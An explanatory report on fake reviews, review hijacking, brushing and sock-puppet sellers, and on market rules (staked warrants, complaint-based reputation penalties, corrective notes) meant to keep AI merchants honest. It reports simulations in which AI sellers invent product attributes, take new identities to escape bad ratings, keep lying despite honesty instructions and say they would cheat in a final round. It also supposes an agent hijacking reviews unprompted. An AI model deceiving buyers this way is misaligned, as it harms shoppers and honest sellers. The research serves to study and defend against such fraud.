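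Behaviour gives fakes away more reliably than wording. In another investigation, Which? looked at a business with a near-perfect Trustpilot score and found that 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. Any one of those reviews could have been genuine. Trustpilot's own software looks for patterns of this kind, such as unusual reviewing activity and signs of coordination, and it caught more than 90% of the fakes that the company removed in 2025. (That is a share of the fakes it found, so it doesn't show how many got through.)

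### Attacks on rivals

Review rings also sell negative reviews of a client's competitors, according to a report from Canada, *Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews* (Foran, 2026). The attacker needs an account and a believable complaint, and must first buy the competitor's product if only buyers can leave reviews. To the marketplace, the result looks like a complaint from any other unhappy customer. Unlike fake praise, a fake complaint has a victim with a strong reason to report it. The victim may notice that the complaint matches no order or describes a part the product doesn't have, but can't easily tell which of several competitors is responsible.

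In a crowded market, a seller probably gains more per fake review by praising its own product than by attacking a rival's, even though one-star ratings move an average a long way. The formula for Claude Sonnet 4's choices in the mock shop gives a rough comparison. If eight kettles each have a 12.5% share, eight fake five-star reviews for one of them raise its share to about 18.9%. Two fake one-star reviews of a rival cut the rival's share to about 8.0%. The lost sales spread over seven other kettles, so the attacker gains only 0.6 percentage points, less than half as much per review as with the five-star reviews.

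The result reverses when there are only two sellers. Either method takes the dishonest seller from 50% to about 62%, but the attack needs two reviews instead of eight. Businesses with one or two close competitors, such as the only two locksmiths in a town, should therefore be more tempted to attack than sellers of plain kettles.

### Trustpilot ratings after new AI models

Lerman and colleagues looked for traces of AI in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024, without trying to identify who wrote any particular review. They reasoned that if people use AI to manipulate reviews, the reviews should change soon after AI gets cheaper or better.

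They listed ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices, released a new model or did both, and compared reviews from the seven days before each date with reviews from the seven days after, about 2.8 million in all. Verified reviews served as the control group, much as Expedia did in the study of hotel replies. Trustpilot has linked these reviews to a confirmed transaction or experience, so they are harder to fake. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as the change in unverified reviews minus the change in verified ones.

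The table shows the changes after adjustment for the company and the calendar week.

| | Verified reviews | Unverified reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | +0.0045 stars | −0.0126 stars | −0.0171 stars |
| Share of one-star reviews | −0.13 points | +0.21 points | +0.34 points |
| Share of five-star reviews | +0.06 points | −0.40 points | −0.46 points |

Unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, and all three differences are statistically significant. The changes in verified reviews alone could be due to chance. The effect was strongest three to five days after the date and then faded. The two kinds of review showed no sign of diverging in the week before the date, which supports the comparison.

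These changes are small. About 560,000 unverified reviews were posted in the ten weeks after the dates, and 0.34% of that is roughly 1,900 one-star reviews. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the calculation gives a company with one review on a given day as much weight as a company with 200.

New models drove the result. Lerman and colleagues found clear effects for the four dates with only a model release, including those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but little effect for the four dates with only a price cut or the two with both. Price cuts probably mattered little because generating a review already cost almost nothing compared with paying someone to post it. In March 2023, a dollar was enough to generate about 900 reviews of average length (33 words, with a 500-token prompt). By July 2024, it was enough for nearly 10,000.

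The shift was also concentrated among companies with the fewest reviews (50 to 80 over the two years, as the analysis excluded companies with fewer than 50) and those with the most (over 431). After model releases, companies more often received 20 to 99 unverified reviews in a single day, as one would expect if someone posted them in batches.

### What the Trustpilot study can say about AI authorship

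Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies used the new models to attack competitors, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data who wrote a review or why. The results fit at least three explanations.

They favour the first. They argue that posting fake negative reviews is less risky than self-promotion, which has an obvious beneficiary, and that a better model helps more with detailed complaints because these are harder to invent than generic praise. Small companies are easy to damage, and large ones have many customers to lose.

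Trustpilot's filtering could also be responsible, because the researchers saw only the reviews that survived it. If Trustpilot removed more fake five-star reviews after a model release, perhaps because there were more of them, the remaining reviews would look more negative even if attacks had not increased. Lerman and colleagues consider a general change in filtering unlikely because the effect is concentrated in certain companies, but they can't rule out a more selective change.

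The number of reviews gives some support to this alternative. The share of one-star reviews can rise without their number rising, and the researchers found no reliable increase in the number of unverified reviews. In the simplest comparison, the number of unverified one-star reviews fell slightly relative to verified ones, but the researchers discount that result because the two kinds were already following different trends before the dates.

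The last possibility is that real customers wrote the reviews with AI's help. Someone with a grievance may finally write a complaint after trying a new chatbot. Such a review would be AI-written but not fake, and the study design can't distinguish it from a fake one.

Similarity among reviews might have been more direct evidence of AI, because the researchers expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more than human ones do. But when they measured each company's reviews, neither similarity nor length had changed after the dates. This doesn't count heavily against AI authorship, since a good model told to vary its style might leave no such trace, but it leaves the timing as the main evidence for it.

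The timing suggests a link to AI, since the pattern appeared around several different model releases. But ten release dates is a small sample, no matter how many reviews surround each one. It also isn't obvious why a somewhat better model would change 33-word reviews within days, when older models could already write them. The study is good evidence that unverified reviews changed in some way after model releases, but weaker evidence that AI-written attacks caused the change.

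The method also can't measure the overall share of AI-written reviews, because it detects only sudden changes. It would miss a broker who used the same model at a steady rate throughout 2024. For this reason, and because Trustpilot had already removed many fakes, Lerman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on AI activity, but that holds only if AI caused the shift. The results also cover only reviews of companies on one website, so they may not apply to product reviews on a marketplace.

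### Fake orders

A verified-purchase label is harder to obtain, but sellers can get one by faking the purchase. In this practice, called brushing, a seller pays someone a small fee to place an order, or places one using another person's details. The marketplace usually requires a delivery, so the seller posts an empty box or a cheap trinket to an accomplice or a stranger. The marketplace then records a payment, a tracking number and a completed delivery. The order counts as a sale, which can raise the listing in search results, and the account that placed it can leave a five-star review marked as a verified purchase.

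Brushing costs more than just posting a review. The figures here are invented but plausible. On the $40 kettle, the seller gets the price back minus a $6 commission, and pays $4 for postage and $3 to the person who placed the order, a total cost of $13 per review. The eight reviews that raise the importer's average by a tenth of a star would cost $104. An AI agent could place the orders and write the reviews, but it would save only part of the $3.

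The parcels can also expose brushing, because strangers sometimes report receiving things they never ordered. But such reports are poor evidence of how common brushing is. In 2020, thousands of people around the world received packets of seeds in the post, and many officials suspected brushing. Journalists later traced every parcel they could fully research to an earlier order, often one the recipient had forgotten.

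### Reviews taken from another product

Review hijacking uses one product's reviews to sell another, so it needs no fake reviews. Marketplaces attach reviews to a listing rather than to the product itself, so a seller can take an old listing with good reviews, replace the title, photos and description with those of a different product, and keep the ratings. A seller can also add the new product as a "variation" of the old one, as if it were another colour, so that both share their reviews. *Demand for fake business reviews has skyrocketed this year*, an article on a British business site, calls taking reviews from high-performing products "catalogue abuse" and names it as one of the biggest problems.

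Suppose the importer also sells silicone spatulas, which have 600 ratings averaging 4.7 stars. If the kettle joins that listing, the combined average is (600 × 4.7 + 50 × 4.2) / 650, or 4.66 stars. The kettle gains almost half a star, and a detector for AI-written text would not flag the reviews, because real customers wrote all of them.

The marketplace sees only a listing edit, and sellers also edit listings for legitimate reasons, such as correcting mistakes, showing new packaging or adding sizes. The old reviews reveal the hijacking, because a buyer who reads them will find that they describe a spatula, not the kettle now on sale. An AI shopper that sees only the average rating and the number of reviews will miss this. Marketplaces could use language models to compare reviews with the current description, and a mismatch this large should be easy to detect.

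Changes within the same kind of product are harder to judge. If the importer fixes the leaking lid and keeps the listing, the old complaints about leaks no longer apply, but the comments on capacity still do. If the importer switches to a cheaper factory, the old praise may be worthless even though the listing's text hasn't changed.

An AI merchant could hijack reviews without being told to. An agent that can edit listings and has the goal of raising sales may find that a new product sells far better on an old product's page, which already has reviews, than on a new page. It would then keep using the old page unless a rule or its training prevented it.

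### One operator behind many sellers

An operator with several seller accounts can escape a bad reputation by abandoning an account when its ratings collapse and selling through the others. Computer scientists call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. The multiple accounts also create a false impression of competition.

An operator who runs several shops as separate businesses needs a registration and a way to receive money for each account. The marketplace can connect the shops through shared bank details, addresses or stock. It could once compare their writing too, but a language model can easily give each shop its own style. Attempts to open fraudulent accounts are common. TikTok Shop closed over 700,000 seller accounts for fraudulent sales in the first half of 2025 and blocked 1.4 million attempted registrations, though these figures don't show how many had the same operator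 or involved AI.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a deceptive seller with multiple identities in a "Lemon Market", named after Akerlof's used-car example. Twelve seller identities offered cars to twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive agent controlled none, three, six or nine of the identities. It sold only poor cars but described them as better ones, using five different writing styles. All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4.

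In each round, a buyer sees up to five random car listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and either bids on one or passes. After a purchase, the buyer learns the car's true quality and can vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among the last ten. New seller identities start at 0.8, and the operator replaces any identity that falls below 0.3 with a new one.

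A buyer's gain is the car's true value minus the price. A car in mint condition is worth $50,000, so an honest seller who charges $46,000 leaves the buyer $4,000 better off. A poor car is worth $5,000. If the operator sells it as a good one for $30,000, the buyer loses $25,000, more than six times the gain from the honest sale.

With three false identities, the operator took less than 5% of all sales revenue, whichever model did the buying. With nine, it took 10–17%, and Claude and GPT buyers lost more to it than Gemini buyers did. The nine identities made up 75% of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the bad cars. But they also became more reluctant to buy anything, and bids fell from about ten per round with three false identities to six with nine. If each seller has one listing, a buyer in the nine-identity market still sees at least one honest car 84% of the time, so some honest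 sellers probably lost sales.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputation scores while the false identities fell to 0.4–0.5, but the buyers didn't consistently act on the difference. A rule against buying from sellers below 0.7 would have excluded the false identities whose scores had fallen, but not new ones, which start at 0.8. A threshold high enough to exclude those would also exclude honest new sellers, who start at the same score.

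Karten and colleagues gave buyers a defensive prompt called the Skeptical Guardian. It contains typical prices for each level of quality, a warning that some sellers lie, and an instruction to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. When the operator used six false identities and the buyers ran on Gemini, the prompt cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30% with little effect on the number of purchases. Buyers had been making heavy losses overall but nearly broke even with the prompt.

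The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to spot deceptive listings. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92% as the market got harder, and it bought from sellers using false identities 11% of the time. It may have been too cautious, since it accepted honest offers only 17–33% of the time.

New identities are free and instant in the simulation, which exaggerates the threat compared with a marketplace that checks documents. The simulation also understates the threat in one respect, because only real buyers could vote. On a real marketplace, the operator could also buy five-star reviews for each new shop.

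## How penalties and guarantees can make honest listings pay

A marketplace operator has usually never seen a product such as the importer's kettle, so it can't simply find and delete every false claim. It learns about the product from ratings, returns and complaints that arrive after the sale. Researchers have designed rules that use this limited information to make lying less profitable, so that even a seller who cares only about profit has a reason to be accurate.

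### What complaints tell a platform

Suppose 1,000 people buy the kettle, and its false keep-warm claim misleads 100 of them. (The rest never cared about keeping water warm.) If 60% of the misled buyers complain, and 5% of the others complain by mistake, the platform receives 60 + 45 = 105 complaints. An honest listing would have drawn 50. Leaving out random variation, Yang and colleagues write the relationship as:

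D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H)

D is the complaint rate and H is the share of buyers that the listing misled. A misled buyer complains with probability p_det, and any other buyer with probability p_false.

The platform observes only D, so it can't tell whether a rate of 10.5% comes from a lying seller or from an honest one whose courier damages the packages. If buyers can't detect a lie, p_det is no higher than p_false, and the false listing draws no more complaints than a true one.

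### Staking money on a claim

A warrant is money that a seller stakes on a claim and forfeits if a buyer shows the claim is false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market, to compare ratings alone with ratings plus warrants. Ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers trade for ten rounds. A good product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4, but the seller can advertise it as good and charge $8.

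In the market with warrants, a seller may stake $8 on the claim that a product is good. Buyers discover the true quality after the purchase and can then pay $1 to challenge the claim. If the claim was false, they receive the $8.

| What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good, and keeps the money | $6 | −$4 |
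| Does the same with a warrant, and loses a challenge | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers successfully challenge a share p of the warranted lies, a lie earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is above one quarter. This threshold is the $2 the seller saves by making the poor product, divided by the $8 stake. The selling price doesn't affect it because honest and dishonest sellers charge the same.

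In the earlier lemons example, a bad kettle cost $25 less to supply than a good one, so by the same division the stake has to be more than $25/p, where p is the share of cheated buyers who challenge. If half of them challenge, it has to exceed $50. If only one in fifty finds out and challenges, the importer would have to stake more than $1,250 on a $40 kettle.

One quarter is also too low a threshold for a seller who is short of money. Sellers in the simulation can spend $18 a round on production, enough for nine poor products or for four good ones and a poor one. The honest mix earns $17. Nine warranted lies earn 9 × (6 − 8p), which is less than $17 only when p is above about 0.51, assuming the stakes don't come out of the same $18.

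Warrants are optional, so a liar can leave them off. The design depends on buyers refusing to pay the high price for a claim without a warrant. If they do, honest sellers will attach warrants, which cost them nothing when the claim is true, and liars won't be able to afford to copy them. Buyers can then use the warrant to distinguish true claims from false ones, which they can't do from the words "stainless steel interior" alone.

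Ordinary guarantees already work somewhat like this. *100% Guaranteed Not a Guarantee*, from the American think tank AEI, notes that firms that guarantee their products often gain a good deal of business, but it describes several challenges in extending the idea to guarantees of truth.

### AI sellers with ratings alone

In every round, Lei and colleagues interviewed the sellers in the ratings-only market about five ways to exploit ratings. Each question offered a dishonest option and an honest one, and the researchers kept the answers out of the agents' memory. The table shows how often the sellers chose the dishonest option.

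| Opportunity | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Sell poor quality in the last round, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Drop a bad reputation by starting again under a new identity | 63% |
| Sell poor quality at the start, before buyers know anything | 43% |
| Cut prices to build up a rating quickly, perhaps to exploit it later | 23% |
| Cheat while recent ratings are not yet visible | 16% |

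Every seller in every run thus answered that it was ready to cheat at the end, but the question was hypothetical. The agent had to imagine that the current round was the last and that its reputation would then be deleted, so a seller could answer yes in round two without having planned to cheat. The question about identities likewise stated that the seller had many bad reviews because of its own fraud, whether or not this was true.

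The sellers' behavior supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. They took a new identity about 11 times per run, and they wrote more about deception in their reasoning in rounds 8 to 10. But they cheated far less than they could have. Buyers had so much money that every listed product sold, whatever the seller's rating, so a seller who cared only about profit would have lied about everything from the first round.

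### What changed with warrants

The next table compares the two markets, with averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Good products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Poor products sold as poor | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False sales fell from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, but the drop is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. Sellers and buyers were both better off, because a good product creates $8 of value to share and a poor one only $2.

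The reason the sellers behaved better is less clear. The profits in the table equal $4 for each good product, $1 for each poor one sold honestly and $6 for each false sale. The buyers' gains add up in the same way, with a loss of $4 for each false sale. So unless the totals leave out penalties, no seller forfeited a stake. Presumably the sellers who still lied either left the warrant off, as theory predicts, or were not challenged.

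Every product sold whether or not it had a warrant, so a seller who lied without one still earned the full $6. The stakes gave sellers a financial reason not to attach a warrant to a lie, but no financial reason to stop lying. The sellers' prompt in this market may have discouraged much of the lying instead, because it explained the penalties for misleading claims and included worked examples. If so, other models might react differently. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

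The ratings-only baseline was also unstable. In the runs with the interviews, sellers listed about 132 poor products as good, nearly three times as many as in the runs used for the comparison.

### The price-war message

Lei and colleagues then let the sellers talk to one another and posted bad news in their channel. With ratings alone, 7 to 10 false sales per run followed each message, compared with 45.8 without any messages. The table shows the additional effect of warrants.

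| Message to the sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due and the account is nearly empty | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut prices by 18–25% | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants evidently failed to prevent cheating after the price-war message. Lei and colleagues conclude that warrants are weakest when pressure squeezes profit margins, but the simulation fixes all prices, so the sellers were reacting to the text of the message and not to an actual drop in margins.

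The stake might work better than this in a real price war. If the price of a good product fell from $8 to $6, an honest sale would earn $2, an unchallenged lie $4 and a lost challenge −$4. The threshold would still be one quarter. Warrants would become a problem only if the price fell below the $4 that a good product costs to make, because honest sellers of good products would then lose money on each sale. With five runs, the difference between 9.8 and 8.0 is also too small to show whether warrants helped a little or not at all.

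### Human buyers and warranted products

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) had people shop in a similar market. They report that staked claims limited deception in an experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. According to Lei and colleagues, the sellers in this experiment were language models, and honest sellers made higher profits with warrants. The experiment complements TruthMarketTwin, where the buyers were also software.

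*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by the same researchers, gives more detail about an experiment of the same size. The sellers in that experiment were seven scripted bots. One always cheated, one was always honest and attached a warrant, and one, which the researchers called "the politician", was honest for two rounds and then cheated until it made a sale. If the two papers describe the same experiment, it shows how people respond to warrants but not whether warrants would stop an AI merchant from lying.

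Half of the participants shopped in a market with ratings only and half in one with ratings and warrants. In each of up to seven rounds, they saw seven products and could buy up to three. With ratings held equal, a product with a warrant sold about 0.49 units a round. A product without one sold 0.19 units if other sellers could offer warrants and 0.37 if nobody could. A warrant also made a seller's first sale come about three rounds earlier, which would help an honest newcomer without reviews. But an honest seller who couldn't afford the stake would have been better off in a market without warrants.

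Buyers gained less in the market with warrants. Warranted products cost 12 instead of 10, and buyers had the same amount to spend, so total sales fell by 11.4%. Without a warrant, a good product left the buyer 4 better off and a falsely advertised one left the buyer 4 worse off, while a warranted product left the buyer 2 better off either way. Paying extra for the warrant therefore made sense only if more than a quarter of the unwarranted claims were false. Some buyers also challenged true claims, hoping to win the stake, and lost the fee.

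Sellers can also have non-financial reasons to honor a claim. In a laboratory experiment with people, Grodeck (2023) had sellers advise buyers on whether to insure a purchase. Buyers became more willing to buy, and sellers became more likely to cooperate. The explanation is that giving this advice makes sellers feel worse about cheating afterwards. AI merchants may not feel this discomfort, so the result might not apply to a market of agents.

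### A penalty for complaints above a forgiven level

Warrants need a buyer who objects and somebody to settle the dispute. Yang and colleagues instead designed a rule that lowers a seller's rating automatically and needs nothing but the complaint rate. They named it CARP, for Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty:

P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

P is how much reputation the seller loses in a round. The seller's current reputation r runs from 0 to 1, and shoppers see it as zero to five stars. D is the complaint rate, as before. The platform chooses c, the overall strength of the penalty. τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, and λ sets how much more severely it penalizes well-rated sellers. Reputation also recovers a little each round, by ρ × (1 − r).

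The forgiven part protects honest sellers. Suppose the platform subtracted c × D, with c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, and 5% of an honest seller's customers complained by mistake. The seller would lose 0.025 a round, and its reputation would settle at 0.75, or 3.75 stars, where the recovery equals the loss. With τ = 0.075, a steady 5% complaint rate doesn't lower its reputation.

Yang and colleagues treat trusted sellers more severely because they assume that buyers check those sellers' claims less carefully. Fewer misled buyers then complain, so each complaint has to count for more. Their value for λ, about 3.6, means that a buyer misled by an unrated seller is 4.6 times as likely to complain as one misled by a five-star seller.

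Take a complaint rate of 17.5%, which is 0.1 above the forgiven level, and again let c be 0.5.

| Reputation before | 1 + λr | Penalty | Reputation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (4.5 stars) | 4.24 | 0.212 | 0.688 (3.4 stars) |
| 0.2 (1 star) | 1.72 | 0.086 | 0.114 (0.6 stars) |

The trusted seller loses more than a star for the same complaint rate, and the other seller less than half a star. (The small recovery is left out.)

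The platform can estimate τ by taking the complaint rates of the sellers with the lowest rates, who are probably honest, and adding a margin. It can't estimate λ from its own data, because it never learns which buyers a listing misled. The severity for trusted sellers therefore rests on an assumption about human behaviour that nobody has tested here. The assumption could be wrong, since people who expect a lot from a five-star seller might complain more readily when disappointed.

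### Honest sellers' sales under each rule

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with other rules in their market of brand-catalogue merchants, whose agents mostly ignored instructions to be honest. The table shows the share of its normal sales that an honest seller kept despite mistaken complaints.

| Rule | What it does with complaints | Sales kept |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Ignores them | 100% |
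| Constant penalty | Subtracts a fixed multiple of the complaint rate | 91% |
| Moving average (EWMA) | Gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
| Beta reputation | Averages the seller's whole history | 96% |
| CUSUM | Adds up excess complaints and acts once the total passes a limit | 96% |
| CARP without τ | Punishes trusted sellers more and forgives nothing | 89% |
| CARP | Punishes trusted sellers more and forgives a rate up to τ | 100% |

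CARP also had the best combined result on all four models, counting both the buyers that listings misled and the sales that honest sellers lost. Removing the forgiven level, τ, changed CARP from the best rule for honest sellers to the worst, so most of its fairness comes from τ.

The perfect score follows almost directly from setting τ above the rate of mistaken complaints. Small sellers on a real marketplace would do worse. If the importer sells 40 kettles a month and each buyer has a 5% chance of complaining by mistake, four or more will complain in about one month out of seven, putting the complaint rate at 10% or higher, above the forgiven level. Mistaken complaints would almost never reach 10% for a seller of 1,000 kettles. A platform could wait for more sales before judging small sellers, but that would give a dishonest newcomer longer to cheat.

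Complaint rates also differ between products. Glass kettles break in transit more often than steel ones, so a single τ for all kettles would penalize honest sellers of glass kettles. If most sellers in a category lie, even the lowest complaint rates may come from dishonest sellers, which would raise the estimate of τ.

### Getting the merchant to react

A lower rating protects buyers by sending fewer of them to a dishonest merchant, but lower ratings alone did not make the agents more honest. Even when their ratings and sales fell, the agents invented product attributes about as much as before, apparently because they did not connect the losses with the attributes they had added.

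Yang and colleagues therefore added SPARC, a short note that software inserts into the merchant's instructions after a round in which its reputation fell. The note, which never mentions honesty, says that the last change to the listing is hurting the merchant and tells it to reverse that change. Merchants that received this note went back to fabricating as soon as their ratings recovered, so a second version stays in the instructions for the rest of the run and reminds the merchant of the harm the change did.

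With the lasting note, Llama 3.3 70B fabricated about 20% of the attributes it added and Gemma 3 27B fabricated about 16%, roughly 60 percentage points less than when merchants faced no penalty and received a neutral note about organizing their work. The reductions were 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A standing explanation that unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales reduced fabrication much less, to near 50%.

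Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest rather than obedience, but the experiment can't fully separate the two. The note contains an order to undo a change, and every group of merchants that received it also suffered the penalty, so some may simply have obeyed. Buyers benefit either way, but an agent that only obeys the note may not look for false claims that the note doesn't mention.

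SPARC would run in the seller's software, though a marketplace could send a similar warning through its own dashboard. Sellers might welcome the warning because it is about their sales. The warning can also be wrong. If the kettle's rating falls because a courier lost a week's parcels, and the importer has just added the true capacity to the listing, the agent would get a warning to remove the capacity.

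### Merchants that exploit the forgiven level

A seller who knows about τ could lie just enough to stay below it. Yang and colleagues told their agents to try this without giving them the exact value, and the agents misjudged it. They fabricated 47–77% of the attributes they added, their ratings collapsed, and under CARP they misled 24–35% of buyers. The range was about the same under the moving average and the Beta rule, but rose to 52–71% under CUSUM because the agents could keep selling until it reacted.

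A better calculator would do less harm, since it has to keep its complaints down. From the formula for D, the largest share of buyers that a seller can mislead without any penalty is:

H = (τ − p_false) / (p_det − p_false)

If the complaint threshold (τ) is 7.5% and the rate of mistaken complaints (p_false) is 5%, the seller can mislead up to 4.5% of buyers when 60% of misled buyers complain, and up to 17% when 20% do. If only 7.5% of misled buyers complain, the seller can mislead everyone. Yang and colleagues found that a perfectly calculating seller misled 2.3% of buyers in their standard market, and 12.5% when the rate of mistaken complaints rose to 20%.

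The steeper penalty for trusted sellers doesn't close this gap, because it multiplies only the complaints above τ. If buyers trust a five-star seller too much to complain, its complaint rate may never exceed τ.

### Who decides that a claim was false

In TruthMarketTwin and the human experiment, software had access to each product's true quality and settled every challenge correctly. For real markets, the working paper proposes a jury of platform users, and notes that the Chinese delivery service Meituan and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Idle Fish already let users judge disputes. A jury can easily decide whether a kettle has a keep-warm button, but it will struggle if the buyer's photo shows a plastic interior and the importer says the photo is of another kettle.

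Even occasional mistakes by the jury would attract dishonest challenges. With TruthMarketTwin's numbers, a buyer pays a $1 fee to challenge a claim and receives $8 if the challenge succeeds, so challenging true claims is profitable if the jury wrongly upholds more than one in eight of those challenges. If the platform raised the fee to $4, the jury would have to wrongly uphold more than half of them. But a buyer who really had been cheated would also have to put up $4, and would hesitate unless fairly sure of winning. Refunding the fee to buyers who win would reduce that hesitation.

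Challenges also take time and money. A laboratory test of the steel in a $40 kettle could easily cost more than the stake. A platform can afford the test if it settles the question for every buyer of the kettle at once, but hardly for one buyer.

### False complaints and new names

CARP treats a rival's false complaint like any other complaint. Yang and colleagues tested it with random mistakes, but not with complaints aimed at a particular seller. If the importer has sold 100 kettles and five buyers have complained by mistake, three more complaints from fake buyers bring the rate to 8/103, or 7.8%, which is above the forgiven level. About 15 fake buyers in total bring it to 17.5%. An importer with 4.5 stars then loses more than one star, as in the worked example. The attack works best against well-rated sellers with modest sales, the ones buyers would most want to keep.

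Warrants are harder to abuse this way because the rival has to win a dispute about a specific claim. A platform that uses complaint rates could also require evidence, such as a returned kettle, but honest buyers would then complain less often too.

Sellers who return under new names are the bigger problem for any penalty on ratings, because they leave the bad rating behind. Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants for future work. A forfeited stake stays lost even if the seller changes its name, and five shops making the same claim need five sets of stakes. This is probably the best argument for warrants on a marketplace where new accounts are easy to open.

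The stakes have to stay locked up until buyers have had time to object. If the importer sells 500 kettles in a 30-day period and stakes $50 on each, that ties up $25,000. At 10% interest a year, the cost is only about 41 cents per kettle. But a new business may not have the $25,000, so an honest beginner could find the requirement harder to meet than a fraudster with money.

Neither design can do much about claims that buyers can never check, such as whether a plastic lid releases a chemical into hot water. Nobody complains, so CARP treats the seller as honest, and nobody challenges the claim, so the seller keeps the stake. A larger stake can make up for challenges being rare, but it doesn't help if nobody challenges the claim at all, so somebody has to test the lid.

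### Showing what the platform already knows

Platforms can check some claims against their own evidence. In software marketplaces, the operator can observe the tools running, so *Toolflation* proposes showing next to each description which fields the tool actually returned, for example "bestseller rank: 27 of 30 products". An AI shopper would then not have to rely on the seller's word. The seller of the contact database that posed as a product-data tool could still write a false description, but the record beside it would show that it was false.

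Such records can also put pressure on sellers who stay silent. If the seller of the best tool can prove that it returns 12 fields, shoppers will suspect that a tool without a record returns fewer. The next-best seller then wants to show its record too, and so on, until only sellers with nothing to show lack one. This works only if shoppers notice that a record is missing and draw the right conclusion. Nobody has yet tested the proposal with AI shoppers.

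A marketplace for physical goods has fewer records to show. For the kettle, they might cover these claims:

| Claim | What the platform could show |
|---|---|
| "Ships within 24 hours" | Dispatch times for past orders |
| "Few returns" | The share of buyers who sent the kettle back |
| "Weighs 1.1 kg" | The weight measured in its own warehouse |
| "Keep-warm function" | Only indirect signs, such as buyers' reasons for returns |
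| "Boils a litre in under 3 minutes" | Nothing, unless it pays for a test |
| "No harmful chemicals in the lid" | Nothing, unless it pays for a test |

The records are strongest on delivery and weakest on the product itself, which is where the AI merchants in the experiments made things up. A platform could pay for tests of a random sample of kettles and publish the results. This would also make warrants more effective, since a test can expose a false claim that no buyer would have noticed. But a result applies only to the version tested, so an importer who changes factories would need a new test.

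Some evidence from eBay suggests that empty claims are less effective when other sellers can prove theirs. The economists Daniel Elfenbein, Raymond Fisman and Brian McManus studied sellers who said, in the months after Hurricane Katrina, that they gave to charity. Buyers cared about such giving but had trouble verifying it. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, unsupported claims had little effect on buyers when other sellers made verifiable promises. Those sellers and buyers were people, and charity is not a product attribute, but the result suggests that a platform can help by giving honest sellers a way to prove what they say, even if it doesn't catch every liar.

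eBay already gives some sellers a mark of approval. Its Top-Rated Seller badge appears in the search results and can bring a seller more visibility, credibility and sales, as Sifat and Alam (2026), in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, explain. A badge compresses a seller's whole record into one sign, which is convenient for a person in a hurry. It doesn't tell the buyer whether this particular kettle has a steel interior. AI shoppers could read a detailed record as easily as a badge, so a platform that serves them has less reason to compress it. The platform would have to keep faked purchases out of the record, because an importer who orders its own kettles and never returns them can make the return rate look excellent.

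## What marketplaces allow, forbid and remove

Real marketplaces mostly rely on publishing rules, looking for listings that break them and taking those listings down, which is simpler than using warrants or complaint formulas. Amazon and Etsy both rewrote their rules in 2026 to account for AI. Amazon's changes mainly cover the software that operates a seller's account, and Etsy's mainly cover what sellers offer and what buyers see.

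| | Amazon | Etsy |
|---|---|---|
| May software run the account? | Yes, but Amazon can order an agent to stop | Only partly, since listings need human involvement |
| Must an agent identify itself? | Yes, as an automated system | Not under the October 2026 changes |
| What must sellers tell buyers about AI? | Nothing under the March 2026 changes | That they used AI to create the item |
| What must the photos show? | The main image needs a pure white background | Most listings need one unaltered photo of the real item |
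| How often may a listing change? | No limit in the March 2026 changes | No limit in the October 2026 changes |

The last row matters for an AI merchant that works by trial and error. Without a limit on edits, it can rewrite the kettle's title every hour and keep whichever version sells best. A limit would slow that down, but it would also delay an honest seller who needs to correct a mistake.

### Amazon's conditions for seller agents

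Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* added an Agent Policy to its contract with sellers. Any AI agent that uses Amazon's services must clearly identify itself as an automated system, comply with the policy at all times, and stop if Amazon tells it to. Sellers accepted the new terms by continuing to sell. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* (2026) describes these same conditions, which fall well short of a ban despite the article's title.

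Identifying agents lets Amazon deal with many bad listings at once. Suppose a software vendor's agent starts falsely listing a keep-warm function for every kettle it handles, across 3,000 accounts. If Amazon can see which edits came from that agent, it can block the agent the same day and knows which listings to check. Otherwise it would have to find the false claims one by one.

Identifying an agent to Amazon doesn't tell buyers anything, and the announced requirements don't cover whether an agent's claims are true, though Amazon's other listing rules still apply. A seller can also avoid the requirements by pasting in a chatbot's description by hand, because no agent uses the account, and buyers would still see any false claims in the description.

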